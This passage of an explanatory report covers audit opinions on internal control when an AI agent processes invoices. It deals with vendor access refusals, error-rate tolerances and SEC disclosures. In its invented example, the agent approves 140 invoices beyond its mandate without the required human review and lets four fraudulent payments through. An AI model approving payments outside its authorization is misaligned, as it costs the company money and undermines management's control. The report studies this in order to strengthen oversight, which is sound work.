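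The loss may not affect the US opinion on ICFR if the auditor has enough evidence from later months. Losing the log for November and December would be much worse, because the auditor would have little recent evidence about the controls in place at year-end.

A vendor that runs the agent may refuse access and have no suitable SOC 1 report. KPMG warns that companies may have limited ability to rely on a vendor's controls over AI output, and may not be able to see important security measures around the model. The refusal would be much less serious if the company had a fixed rule that rechecked the amount, the match and the bank account.

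If the company has no such rule, the auditor should ask what evidence management has that the vendor's agent works properly. If management has none, that is probably a deficiency in the company's own controls. If management has evidence but the vendor won't let the auditor examine it, and no other procedure can replace that examination, the scope of the audit is restricted. The PCAOB then requires the auditor to withdraw or to disclaim an opinion on ICFR, which means stating that they can't give one. The same applies if management refuses to sign the required written statements about its controls.

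The rules for auditing financial statements are more flexible. Under the international standards, the auditor can give a qualified opinion if the possible effect of the missing evidence is material but confined to part of the accounts. If the effect could be pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. An internal auditor can report a conclusion for eleven months and say that the evidence for March is missing.

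### Whether a tolerated error rate can excuse an unauthorized payment

COSO suggests tolerance ranges for generative AI, which could cover task accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and the speed of model changes. These ranges have some appeal because a system with variable results will fail any test that requires perfection. Auditors already tolerate some deviations by clerks, and a range agreed in advance gives the company a clear point at which to investigate.

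The objection is that a low error rate doesn't make an unauthorized payment acceptable. The PCAOB's definition of ICFR includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". In the invented company, 140 approvals out of 11,000 is a deviation rate of 1.3%, and the four fraudulent payments are 0.04%. A company that tolerated a 2% deviation rate would have seen no reason to investigate the approvals or the payments.

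An average error rate is particularly misleading when someone is looking for a weakness to exploit. If the agent fails to check bank details on 1.3% of ordinary invoices, a fraudster who discovers the cause can send only invoices that trigger the failure. The rate measured on honest invoices is then a poor guide to how much the company could lose.

Uniqus Consultech asks when an error rate becomes a concern for financial reporting, and how a model error differs from a control deviation and a misstatement. In the invoice case, if the agent misreads an amount but a fixed rule stops the invoice, that is only a model error. The 140 approvals were control deviations, because the mandate required a person to review them. Only the four fraudulent payments are known to have caused misstatements. A single tolerance for "errors" would not distinguish between the three.

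Tolerance ranges are reasonable for judging whether the agent matches invoices and chooses ledger accounts well enough, but not for judging whether a payment was authorized. The company should investigate every known breach of the mandate, correct the accounts and try to recover any money it lost, even if the overall exception rate is within the range.

### What companies have disclosed

As of early December 2026, no public filing appears to have named an AI system as the cause of a material weakness, although a full-text search of SEC filings might find one. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 of 3,307 annual reports, or 7%, disclosed material weaknesses. The study covers financial years ending up to 30 June 2025, before many companies used agents in finance. The main causes were poor documentation, too little accounting expertise, IT and access problems, poor segregation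 of duties and inadequate disclosure controls.

One weakness quoted in the study resembles an agent failure. A company's automated controls over tools that imported data from outside processors didn't work properly, so management also had to treat the controls that relied on the data as ineffective. A filing could describe an agent's failure in similarly broad terms. FactSet, for example, reported a material weakness in certain IT processes (Bloomberg Government, *Financial Software Firm FactSet to Tackle Accounting Weakness*, 2026).

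The closest disclosure that names AI concerns a material cyber incident, not a material weakness in financial reporting. In May 2026, CB Financial Services reported that an employee of its bank had put customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth into an unauthorized AI application. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* describes the filing as the first under the SEC's cyber-incident rule to result from an insider's misuse of AI.

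The lack of filings about problems with agents is weak evidence that agents are causing none. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 publicly reported AI incidents to US-listed companies and read the companies' filings for the following 12 months. The companies specifically disclosed only four of the incidents, and another three appeared only through a related legal consequence. The incidents came mostly from a few large technology companies, and the incident database relies on media reports, so it would miss most errors inside a finance department.

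Such errors do seem to occur. In a 2026 survey, more than a quarter of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company (Gaetano, 2026, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). But many errors would never lead to a public report on internal control. The invented company's auditor would tell the audit committee about the six weeks of unchecked bank details, but because the failure is a significant deficiency, it wouldn't by itself lead to an adverse opinion that investors could read.
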